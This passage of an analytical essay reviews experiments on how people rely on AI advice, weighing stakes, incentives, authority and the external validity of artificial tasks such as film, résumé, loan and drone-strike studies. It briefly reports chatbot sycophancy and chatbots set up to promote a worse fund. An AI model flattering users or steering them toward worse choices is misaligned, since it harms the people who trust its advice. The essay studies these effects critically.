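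Johnson changed several kinds of stakes at once in his study of the invented bone disease. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, a warning appeared on the screen, and the bonus was £4.50 but started to shrink below 90% and disappeared at 75%. (Everyone actually received £4.50 in the end.)

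The analysis covers 52 people, 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also followed wrong advice more often, with a median RSR of 0.33 compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

This is odd, because the payment rule rewarded independence. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 images (70%), so a participant who copied every diagnosis would have earned £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the other. Johnson suggests that people who are under pressure and unsure of their own judgment may defer to the AI or feel that it shares the responsibility. That's plausible, but the sample is small, and the study can't separate the effects of the story, the money and the stricter target.

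The story may have had little effect. Participants in both groups gave the diagnosis a median importance of five out of five. Even those who were told that the disease was mild apparently took it very seriously, although it was an invented illness in a creature made of blocks.

Johnson also reports that participants with raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates suggest that the extra time neither helped nor harmed them. In the low-stakes group, a standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that a participant kept a right answer. In the raised-stakes group, the odds hardly changed with time (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1).

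### Paying for one choice in ten

Paying properly for every decision is expensive, so economists often promise to carry out just one of the decisions, chosen at random. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with about 1,500 people, each of whom completed ten of 30 tasks. The tasks included splitting three dollars with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and investing in a stock fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

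The researchers tested whether sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, pushes people further towards what they already favour. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's initial view. But the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a right answer, they also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, they detected no convergence between the two sides.

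The tasks' range of consequences makes them useful for studying stakes. Twenty-four of the 30 could affect someone's pay or lead the researchers to buy a carbon offset. The other six were purely hypothetical, such as saying what one would pay for two bags of coffee. Some tasks affected other people. In one, participants decided how much of a contest winner's three dollars to give to the loser, and the researchers could carry out the decision for two real contestants. The chatbot's influence did not differ significantly between tasks with a moral side and those without.

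This shows that a chatbot's advice can change choices that may have real consequences, but not whether the consequences made any difference, because no task appeared in both a real and a hypothetical version. The hypothetical coffee purchase was the only task in which the chatbot's push towards people's initial leaning came near statistical significance, but one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance.

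The random draw also dilutes the incentive. A $3 bonus with a one-in-ten chance of counting is worth 30 cents on average. In the film-production task, a bonus paid this way would have to exceed about $7.14 to make a minute of checking worthwhile. Participants may not reason this way, and they were asked to treat every decision as the one that would count. Fitzgerald supports such draws as an affordable compromise, but he acknowledges that most experiments on them compare only levels, so little is known about how they change treatment effects.

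### How much a fund choice was worth

An experiment can pay participants real money even though very little of it depends on the decision under study. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants split an income of 100 units between savings and a stock index in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the index and differed only in their fees. For any given investment, one fund was better whatever the market did, but seeing this took some arithmetic.

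Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised this share to 87%, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it to 34%. Human advisers who earned a commission had less influence, raising the share to 80% when they promoted the better fund and lowering it to 49% when they promoted the worse one.

The researchers converted 400 units into £1, and participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50. So the choices were real. But the payoff formula shows how little the choice of fund mattered. The fees were 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value for one fund, and 6 units plus 3% for the other. For someone investing x units per period, the average difference in earnings is:

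|0.06x − 4| × 11.14 units

The figure of 11.14 is the expected final value of one unit invested in each of the six periods, given the odds the researchers set for the index. Participants could invest between 15 and 100 units. At 100, choosing the better fund was worth about 22 units, or less than 6 pence. At 15, where the difference was largest, it was worth about 9 pence. The earlier decision about how much to invest mattered roughly ten times as much as the choice of fund.

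A participant who spent a minute comparing the fees would therefore have gained less than the minute was worth, so it was reasonable to take the chatbot's word. The experiment gives strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people when they have little to gain from checking. Greubel and colleagues are interested in pensions and savings plans, where small fees can compound into large losses over 30 years. Someone with that much to lose has reason to spend an evening comparing fees.

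The stakes for other people were larger. In one version, the investor's bank supposedly provided the chatbot, and another participant, playing the bank, received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. This was almost 30 times the most that the investor could gain on average from the choice. Investors knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but not how much or from which fund, so they couldn't act on it even if they cared. They followed this chatbot about as often as the neutral one.

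### Which results moved with money

Of these experiments, only those on film questions, hotel reviews and the bone disease gave people the same task under different stakes. In the film task, ten cents made people consult the AI less, decline to answer somewhat more often, and answer more accurately when AI was available. Access to AI made people decline less often, and the ten cents did not detectably change the size of that effect. The larger sums made people slower in the diagnosis task, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong in either the diagnosis task or the review task.

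The cost-of-checking calculation helps explain this pattern. The table shows how much more a right decision was worth than a wrong one, and what participants would have gained on average from the 28-point improvement in accuracy assumed for the film-production task. A minute of checking costs 20 cents.

| Task | Value of a right decision | Value of a 28-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fund choice | Up to 9p | Up to 3 cents |
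| Film questions | $0.20 | 6 cents |
| Choice tasks with a $3 bonus, one in ten paid | $0.30 | 8 cents |
| Bone disease, low stakes | 25p | 9 cents |
| Hotel reviews, bonus only | $0.50 | 14 cents |
| Bone disease, raised stakes | 75p | 27 cents |
| Hotel reviews, bonus and deduction | $1.30 | 36 cents |

(The last column converts pounds at roughly $1.30. The figures for the bone disease spread the bonus over the six diagnoses that separate a full bonus from none, and a participant outside that range gained nothing by getting one more right.)

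Only the last two rows exceed 20 cents, and in those conditions larger stakes did not improve reliance. Participants in those two tasks could not have gained 28 points of accuracy from a minute's work, because they had no records to consult and could only look at the same review or image for longer. In the other rows, checking would not have been worth a minute even if it had raised accuracy that much. None of the experiments combined enough money to justify checking with a dependable way to check, such as a producer has when he or she can ring the hotel and ask for the price.

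If overreliance persists despite a small bonus, that is weak evidence that it would persist when a lot is at stake. A small bonus that reduces overreliance also doesn't show that a large one would eliminate it. The difference between ten cents and $50,000 is too large to extrapolate across, and nobody knows how overreliance changes as the stakes rise. Marcoccia and colleagues describe their own incentives as modest and leave open what effect larger or reputational stakes would have. More participants or a design that crosses stakes with treatment would give a more precise estimate of the effect of ten cents, but wouldn't show the effect of larger sums.

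People also don't always check when a lot is at stake. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary investors sometimes put their own savings into funds that charge more for essentially the same investment. Those investors had a strong financial reason to compare fees, but evidently some didn't know there was anything to compare, or found the comparison too hard.

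## Authority, role and responsibility

Besides money, a participant playing a film producer lacks several things that a working producer has. A working producer can send the crew to the town she picks, knows from earlier shoots what can go wrong there, and has colleagues to ask. If the week goes badly, she has to explain herself to a studio that may take it into account when hiring for its next film. Each of these could affect how readily she follows an AI assistant, though not always in the same direction.

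The participant lacks power mostly because they have few options. A producer who doubts a recommendation can postpone the decision, haggle with the hotel or send someone to look at the town, whereas the participant has to pick one of two answers. Because the participant has no way to act on a doubt, it is easier to accept the recommendation, which should raise reliance on both right and wrong advice. Power may also affect effort. University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes online tasks with 161 participants, in which being able to overrule an AI early on made people more motivated and better at understanding the task. But those participants were also only simulating a job, and greater motivation does not necessarily change how much people rely on an AI.

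Not knowing the job should also raise reliance, because people tend to defer when they are unsure. It is less clear that experts are better at judging advice. Almog cites a 2024 study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

When participants have nobody to consult, the AI is their only second opinion, which probably raises reliance as well. But colleagues can also raise reliance by vouching for a system or making it awkward to ignore. Everyone in the experiments on drone strikes and résumés described below decided alone, so whether working alone raises or lowers reliance overall is a guess.

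Having to justify a choice could make people rely on AI less or more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that psychologists typically define accountability as the pressure to justify a judgment. A producer who expects questions may check the figures more carefully, but she may also follow the system because its recommendation gives her a good excuse. A pretend duty to justify a choice is a poor substitute for a real one. In the lemonade experiment in *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior*, participants wrote at least 50 words to convince an imaginary supervisor, but only after they had settled on their recommendations. The paper acknowledges that the task lacked the hierarchical tensions and politics of a real workplace.

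A lasting record of someone's decisions is just as ambiguous, because it can show both which of their overrides went wrong and how often they relied on the AI.

Judges have real authority, a professional role and responsibility for their decisions, and algorithmic recommendations still influence them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in another study followed recommendations 70% of the time. These figures do not show that judges rely on algorithms more than laboratory participants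 do, because the 7% counts only changed predictions, while the 70% includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway.

### The simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked students and online volunteers to decide whether to kill, a decision few people ever face. Participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for "enemy" and four with a tilde for "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

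The participant answered and rated their confidence, and then a robot gave its opinion. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and had said that the final decision was the participant's. It actually processed no images and disagreed in half the trials, regardless of who was right. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct.

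The first experiment took place in a laboratory with undergraduates, who received course credit and worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. The second took place online with Prolific users, who received $4.50 and saw one of three virtual robots.

| | Undergraduates | Prolific users |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 135 | 423 |
| Average age | 21 | 42 |
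| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications that were right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Even a machine that showed its verdict in a text box got people to reverse 65.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the virtual humanoid. (UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's account of the research, states that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The paper's figure is two-thirds of disagreements, which is a different thing.)

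The averages also allow a rough estimate of how selective the students were in abandoning their answers. If their first answers were as accurate as usual in the trials where the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. The same calculation for the Prolific users gives 70% and 62%, which contradicts the paper's statement that they too were less likely to abandon right answers. Either their first answers were unusually accurate when the robot disagreed, or one of the published averages is wrong.

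Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have inferred that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty. That inference depends on how accurate participants thought they were. A participant who knew he was right 72% of the time would expect a robot with 90% accuracy to disagree in about four of the 12 trials, so six might look suspicious. But participants had no feedback, and the students rated their confidence at only 55 out of 100. If that means roughly a 55% chance of being right, the same robot would disagree 5.5 times out of 12, which nobody could tell apart from six. The Prolific users also rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, and switching was reasonable given that belief.

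### Did it matter that nobody would die?

To make the scenario feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of a drone firing a missile, the devastation after a strike, and civilians, including children. They urged participants to treat the task as seriously as possible and explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. If a participant fired, an animation showed the site exploding.

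One objection is that students have no training in identifying targets, have no authority to kill anyone, and know that no one will be hurt. Holbrook and colleagues reply that they wanted a task anyone could understand, in which the stakes felt grave and the right answer stayed unknown, because many important decisions have to be made before anyone can tell who is right. They did not intend to model military procedure. They set the difficulty so that participants would be unsure enough to consider the AI's advice but confident enough to resist it. They admit that the task was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies with military, police or emergency medical personnel.

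The evidence that participants took the task seriously is mixed. They said they did in interviews and questionnaires, but few people who have just seen pictures of dead or endangered children would say they hadn't cared. In the online experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who did not report taking the task seriously, so the remaining sample was bound to look committed. The behavioural evidence is better. In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse a judgment of "ally" than one of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But the pictures made it plain what a decent person should worry about, and participants could have been responding to that.

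The students' lack of military training is probably a weak objection. Remembering whether a photograph had a tick or a tilde on it is not a military skill, so an experienced officer might have done no better and deferred just as often. Real danger might not have helped much either, since taking more care does not help people recall a forgotten symbol that was on the screen for 0.65 seconds. The more important difference is that an officer might be able to wait, ask for another pass over the target or consult an analyst. The experiments measure what people do without those options.

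They are therefore decent evidence that people who are unsure, and have nothing to check, defer to a machine they think is competent. Holbrook told the university that the findings could apply to police officers and paramedics and, to some degree, to someone buying a home. The last seems a stretch, because a house buyer can spend weeks on surveys and second opinions.

A military setting does not guarantee deference, either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Few people would say they had followed a robot blindly, so these comments are weak evidence about behaviour. But they suggest that people may trust what a machine detects more than its moral judgements.

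### Students and professionals reading résumés

If job knowledge protects people from bad advice, professionals should follow bad advice less often than students do. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources (HR) employees. Participants played a recruiter hiring a head of quality management for a car company. They compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. Some also received advice, which was right for 75% of the résumés. Depending on their group, they were told that it came from a prescreening by an AI system called AI-Hire or by a colleague named Julia Schmid.

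The first experiment used 370 students, and the second repeated it with HR employees. These are the shares of decisions that were right:

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| HR employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

When they had only two options, the HR employees followed wrong advice 44% of the time and the students 42%. Much of that is ordinary error, since people without advice got about 32% of the same résumés wrong. The advice seems to have added about 12 percentage points for the HR employees and 11 for the students. In the other three experiments, which tested explanations of the AI's advice, the gap between right and wrong advice was similar, at 14 to 17 points.

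This gives some support for using students in such studies, but the comparison is weaker than the group labels suggest because half of the students had some HR experience. More importantly, the HR employees were no more accurate than the students without advice, so their professional knowledge did not help with this task, which was to check résumés against a list that both groups had. The result therefore shows that professionals can be as susceptible as students when their expertise gives them no advantage. It does not show how they would respond to bad advice about an applicant from an industry they knew well. The HR employees also lacked a recruiter's authority, since the company and the vacancy were invented, and they could not ask Julia Schmid what she had seen.

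In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only mathematical ability because he had built the applications from survey data that included people's maths scores, so he could mark every decision. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

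He expected better AI to make people careless, and a simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking an application, but she finds checking as unpleasant as a 20% risk of getting it wrong. If her AI is right 75% of the time, following it carries a 25% risk, so she checks. If her AI is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so she stops checking and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

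Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with lower-quality AI, and spent less time and effort on each application. More experienced recruiters drove these effects. They benefited from the lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using the higher-quality AI. If these findings are right, experience makes people more independent, which helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is excellent.

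The findings of a study of recruiters using AI have been exaggerated in retelling. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. On Collins's reading of the paper's results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the good one. The group without AI was thus the least accurate, and the two AI groups differed by one percentage point. He adds that the measure highlighted in advance was recruiters' confidence in their decisions, on which the difference only just reached significance with additional controls.

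Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference. The instructions said that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to those words more than to the accuracy rates of 85% and 75%. He suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. Contrary to the popular conclusion, he would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this altogether, because the good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time and their interventions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

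That conclusion seems right for this task, but the task only partly matched the participants' normal work. They were professional recruiters and were paid for good decisions, but guessing maths scores is an unusual task for a recruiter.

### Answering to a manager

None of these participants had a boss who could penalize them for a decision. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam included managers in a laboratory experiment. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgment, and managers then set their bonuses. Some managers could see all the recommendations, while others could see only one or none.

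Managers paid less to people who had overridden the AI, even when the override was justified and led to a better outcome. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research, adds that penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly. The researchers conclude that these penalties lead employees to follow the AI against their better judgment.

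The press release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalties, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. It also claims that the results clearly show overreliance in many organisations, and TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that workers "are now being penalized" for this. A laboratory experiment cannot show either of these things. It does show that people who control someone else's bonus may punish independence, which is a good reason to look for the same behaviour at work.

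Some employers may penalize workers for relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI because they expected an HR manager to mark them down for using it. They were probably right. Workers also scored the profiles of 20 others, with a financial incentive to predict how many questions each person would answer correctly in a later job. They took off 1.08 points for every three additional AI recommendations a person had adopted, which was more than they took off for a wrong answer. Having just gone through the same kind of evaluation did not make them more lenient.

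The two results may differ because the evaluators were judging different things. Someone predicting a worker's performance may read heavy AI use as a sign of low ability, whereas a manager rewarding a single decision may care more about whether it was easy to defend. Economists have modelled both concerns. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how people can be reluctant to use an algorithm's information because following it can reveal low skill. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) instead assumes that deviating from a recommendation carries a penalty, as for a doctor who fears the consequences of skipping a test for a patient the algorithm rates as high-risk.

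A small calculation shows how much this could matter in the film-production task. Let p be the probability that the producer's own choice is right when she and the assistant disagree. If an error costs her b₁ when she has overridden the assistant and b₂ when she has followed it, overriding is the safer course when:

(1 − p) × b₁ < p × b₂, or p > b₁ ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

For an anonymous participant, wrongly overriding the assistant is no worse than wrongly following it, so the participant needs to be only 50% sure of their own choice to override it. If a studio blames a producer twice as much for wrongly overriding the assistant, she needs to be 67% sure. If it blames her twice as much for wrongly following it, she needs to be only 33% sure. A producer who is 60% sure would therefore override the assistant in the experiment and at the second studio, but follow it at the first. If the first studio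 also penalises successful overrides, as the managers in the bonus experiment did, she needs to be more than 67% sure.

An anonymous online task leaves out workplace pressure that could easily reverse a decision, and the size of the resulting error varies by workplace. Researchers cannot correct for this error by assuming that real users are simply more careful.

### Absorbing tasks and lifelike tasks

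Researchers sometimes respond to complaints about realism by making a task more engaging. That may improve attention, but an engaging task can still be unlike the job it represents. The drone experiments used a talking robot, pictures of children and exploding buildings, and participants seem to have cared about the outcome. But the researchers write that the task bears no resemblance to real military methods of detecting threats.

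The résumé task is roughly the opposite. Students in the first experiment had at most 45 seconds per résumé, a limit the researchers chose because real reviews take less than a minute on average. Comparing 16 résumés with a checklist is probably dull, but dull repetition is a large part of screening applicants, and people doing it at work may well skim. A more dramatic version would hold participants' attention better, which might make it a less accurate simulation of real screening.

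A task can also look nothing like a job and still have the feature a study needs. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) studies how people respond when an AI manages their wages, using the Iron Pickaxe Factory, a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. The researchers were dissatisfied with studies that only describe an AI's evaluation, because people may dislike the idea of AI more than the experience of it. For their question, having participants do some work while an AI manages their pay matters more than making the factory look real.

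By the same reasoning, the film-production task would be more like a producer's work if it included a dull folder of hotel quotes, or if a studio executive asked participants afterwards why they ignored the assistant. Better pictures of the set would do little to make it more realistic.

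## What an artificial task can and cannot establish

The differences between the film-production task and a producer's job matter only if a researcher wants to draw conclusions about producers. Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that researchers often aren't trying to generalise in this way, and that critics who fault them for not doing so may be dismissing good research.

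Some experimenters test a theory by checking whether its predictions hold in the laboratory. Suppose someone claims that people follow wrong AI advice only because they are in a hurry. Then people with plenty of time should reject wrong advice whenever the information in front of them counts against it, even if the advice is about an invented film. If they still follow it, the claim is false. Its defender can't object that nobody makes films this way, because the claim made no exception for invented films.

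An experiment can also show what people are capable of, even if they rarely do it. In the simulated drone strikes, participants reversed judgments about whom to kill because a robot that had processed no images disagreed with them. This is worth knowing even if soldiers never take advice from such a robot.

Mook adds that an artificial setting can make a generalisation stronger. The HR employees who followed wrong advice about invented applicants had no manager who might blame them for overriding it. If people defer to a system without that pressure, they may well defer more with it. But this argument works only if the missing features would all increase deference. The HR employees also had no real applicant to harm, which may have made them more willing to defer, and the experiment can't show which absence mattered more.

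Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, take a similar view of theoretical research, arguing that the way it progresses is a reason not to maximise external validity in any single study. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) call Mook's reply particularly elegant, and it does answer a lot of lazy criticism. But it doesn't defend a study whose participants guessed the hypothesis and played along. It also stops applying when a researcher tests a theory on invented films and then advises hospitals about their software, because that advice generalises from the study and needs evidence that the result carries over.

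### Four conclusions and what they require

An artificial task can most easily establish that an effect can occur, for example that AI advice can turn a right choice into a wrong one. The film-production task could establish this despite the flat pay and the imaginary film. The researcher would need participants who first chose the better option, then switched after seeing a wrong recommendation. She would also need a comparison group who chose twice without advice, since some people change their minds anyway. The 60% figure is not enough by itself, because some participants may have picked the worse option before they saw any advice.

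To conclude that a particular mechanism is at work, such as the warning label making people more careful, a researcher needs a task in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. The film-production task can't distinguish careful participants from those who want to please the researcher, but adding a folder of price quotes to check the recommendations against would help. Careful participants should open the folder more often and reject mostly wrong recommendations, whereas those who only want to look careful can reject a few at random without checking. The task doesn't need a realistic subject for this, so it could be about hotels or about medicine for aliens.

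A software designer usually wants to know whether one interface reduces overreliance more than another. For this the levels can be wrong, as long as they are wrong by similar amounts:

measured effect of the label = effect at work + (distortion with the label − distortion without it)

The measured effect is −15 points, so the label would still help at work unless the task exaggerates its effect by 15 points or more. But suppose a third group has to wait ten seconds before accepting a recommendation, and follows wrong advice 50% of the time. The label beats the delay by only five points, so a five-point exaggeration of the label's effect would erase its lead. This is a realistic worry because participants can guess the study's purpose much more easily from a label about mistakes than from a pause. Imagined stakes can also distort the difference between remedies, even when they leave the average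 unchanged. An artificial task is better at showing that a remedy beats doing nothing than at choosing between two decent remedies, which is often what the designer has to do.

The hardest thing to establish with an artificial task is how often people follow wrong advice at work. The participants, decisions, errors, stakes and opportunities to check would all have to resemble those at work, or the researcher would have to know how much to correct for each difference. The film-production task meets none of these conditions, so its 60% figure is not even a rough estimate of how often people follow wrong advice on film sets.

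### Loan advice in a savings bank

Mitchell (2012) notes that researchers also answer doubts about artificial experiments by testing whether the same causal relation holds in field studies. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, likewise stresses that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether customers rely more on AI advice when a human banker has the final say over it. They ran the experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks and then repeated it online. They trained a model on about a million past loans from a lending platform, and 27 bankers made their own recommendations after seeing the model's risk ratings.

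In the autumn of 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches and asked them to decide whether to invest in each of ten personal loans. The customers decided once alone and once with advice, which they were told came from an AI, a banker, or a banker working with an AI. The banker group actually received the same advice as the banker-and-AI group. The researchers measured reliance by whether the final decision matched the recommendation, and adjusted for whether the customer had agreed with it from the start.

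On the four loans where the AI and the banker-and-AI pair gave identical advice, customers followed the AI 68.3% of the time and the pair 79.2%. Across all ten loans, after adjustments, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew the banker had used an AI. The AI and the pair were each right on seven of the ten loans, but the main analysis doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so it measures reliance but not overreliance.

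The setting was real, but the customers were investing the researchers' money. They had €100 for each loan, and the researchers promised to pay out one of the 20 decisions for at least 10% of participants. Any one decision therefore had a guaranteed chance of only one in 200 of being paid out, which made its €100 worth about 50 cents, similar to the bonus in the online study of hotel reviews.

Yang and colleagues report that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. This figure probably overstates the benefit because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives enormous weight to total losses. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding eight such losses in every hundred decisions would produce the 45% but raise the average payoff by only about €8.

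The online version used the same ten loans in the same order, this time with identical advice for everyone:

| | Bank branches, 2021 | Online, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the two groups compared | 87 customers | 87 Prolific users |
| Amount at stake, multiplied by its chance of counting | About €0.50 | About 4p |
| Increase in agreement when a banker was involved | 15.5 points | 7.1 points |

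Yang and colleagues say that the online experiment, run on Prolific, replicates the main findings because the two effects don't differ significantly (p = 0.14). The online effect is in the same direction as the bank effect but less than half the size. Given the standard errors, the bank effect could be anywhere from slightly smaller than the online one to about 19 points larger. A designer could have used the online result to decide correctly whether to involve a banker, but it might not have been enough to judge whether the benefit justified the banker's salary.

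If the gap is real, something other than the branch itself may explain it. The customers were older, had more money at stake, dealt with a research assistant in person, and made their decisions before the release of ChatGPT.

The online version was more useful for studying the mechanism, because Prolific users had time for a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues conclude that emotional trust in the adviser is the main reason people respond to a banker's involvement, especially when they are unsure. That seems too strong, because taking emotional trust into account reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so those who had followed the advice had some reason to report more trust.

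Results from one artificial task may also not apply to a different kind of decision. In the experiments on everyday moral dilemmas, advice was about equally persuasive whether people thought it came from an AI or a philosopher. Someone relying on those results would have expected the banker to make no difference.

### Screening entries for a competition

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social enterprises. In 2024, a group of 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 real entries to a competition on access to health care. The experts were staff members, reviewers and other affiliates. Most of the other screeners were business undergraduates working for course credit.

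Screeners had to pass or fail each entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype, and two were matters of judgment, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations from GPT-4, or recommendations with written reasons. The researchers measured reliance by comparing how often people's verdicts matched GPT-4's with and without its help:

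| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Increase with the recommendation alone | Increase with reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 23 points | 20 points |
| Fail on a matter of judgment | 24% | 20 points | 32 points |

Written reasons made a difference only when the criterion was a matter of judgment. Across all entries, screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations and reasons agreed with it 75% of the time, but those who saw neither agreed with it 54% of the time.

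It is less clear what the decisions affected. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry, but in this study each entry received about 62 verdicts, and Lane and colleagues don't say that these verdicts determined who advanced. Screeners received a flat payment or course credit and had two and a half minutes per entry. The entries and some of the screeners were real, but the consequences may have been little greater than in the film-production task.

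The experiment also can't show overreliance, because nobody knows which entries deserved to pass. GPT-4 recommended failing 28 of the 48 entries, partly because the researchers required a score of at least 75% on every criterion. They call that threshold somewhat arbitrary, and a lower one would have changed some of the "fail" recommendations to "pass".

Lane and colleagues used ratings from MIT Solve's judges as a substitute for right answers. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that both forms of AI help led to better screening than no AI, but that adding reasons increased compliance without improving quality. They also found signs that the reasons may lead people to reject promising but unconventional entries.

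Two of these results agree with laboratory findings. Explanations made people more compliant without making them better judges, as some explanations do in laboratory studies. The AI also influenced experts about as much as it influenced everyone else, just as wrong advice misled HR employees about as much as students. (The exception was that GPT-4's reasons for passing an entry swayed mainly the non-experts.)

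However, Lane and colleagues did not repeat the screening as a laboratory task. The results that agree come from different tasks, done by different people with different AI systems, so their agreement is some reason to trust the direction of these effects but hardly any reason to trust their size. The same is true of the experiments with recruiters and HR employees, who also did their tasks in only one setting.

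### What ten dental specialists found missing

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) criticise artificial tasks in medicine, including their own, in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*. In their study, ten dental specialists used an AI to help diagnose mouth lesions from standardised photographs. The researchers had planned to compare two interfaces, but decided that the most valuable result was the specialists' account of how little the task resembled their work.

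One senior clinician said they would see the patient and consider braces, smoking and age, none of which the photographs showed. Others said they would use such a tool selectively, mainly for difficult cases, rather than for one image after another. They also cared about the risk a wrong diagnosis carries, which an accuracy score does not measure. Turchi and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who argue that making decisions in an uninterrupted series may itself encourage overreliance.

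A laboratory task can misstate how often people follow wrong advice if they use an assistant selectively at work. Participants in the film-production task see advice on every decision, and without the label they follow wrong advice in 20% of their decisions. Suppose a working producer consults the assistant only on the hardest quarter of her decisions, where it is wrong half the time and she follows 80% of its errors. She then follows wrong advice in 40% of the decisions where she asks for help (0.5 × 0.8) and in 10% of all her decisions (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8). The laboratory rate of 20% would be half her rate when she asks for help and double her rate overall.

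The critique's ten interviews show convincingly that the task left out things clinicians use, but interviews are a poor way to measure how much those omissions matter. The researchers did not observe the same people at work, so they can't show that the omissions changed how much the clinicians relied on the AI. Their figures don't suggest heavy reliance during the task, either. The average weight of advice was 0.10 with one interface and 0.14 with the other, so the specialists mostly kept to their first opinions, though the paper doesn't explain how that measure applies to a choice among three diagnoses.

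### Problems that field studies can't avoid

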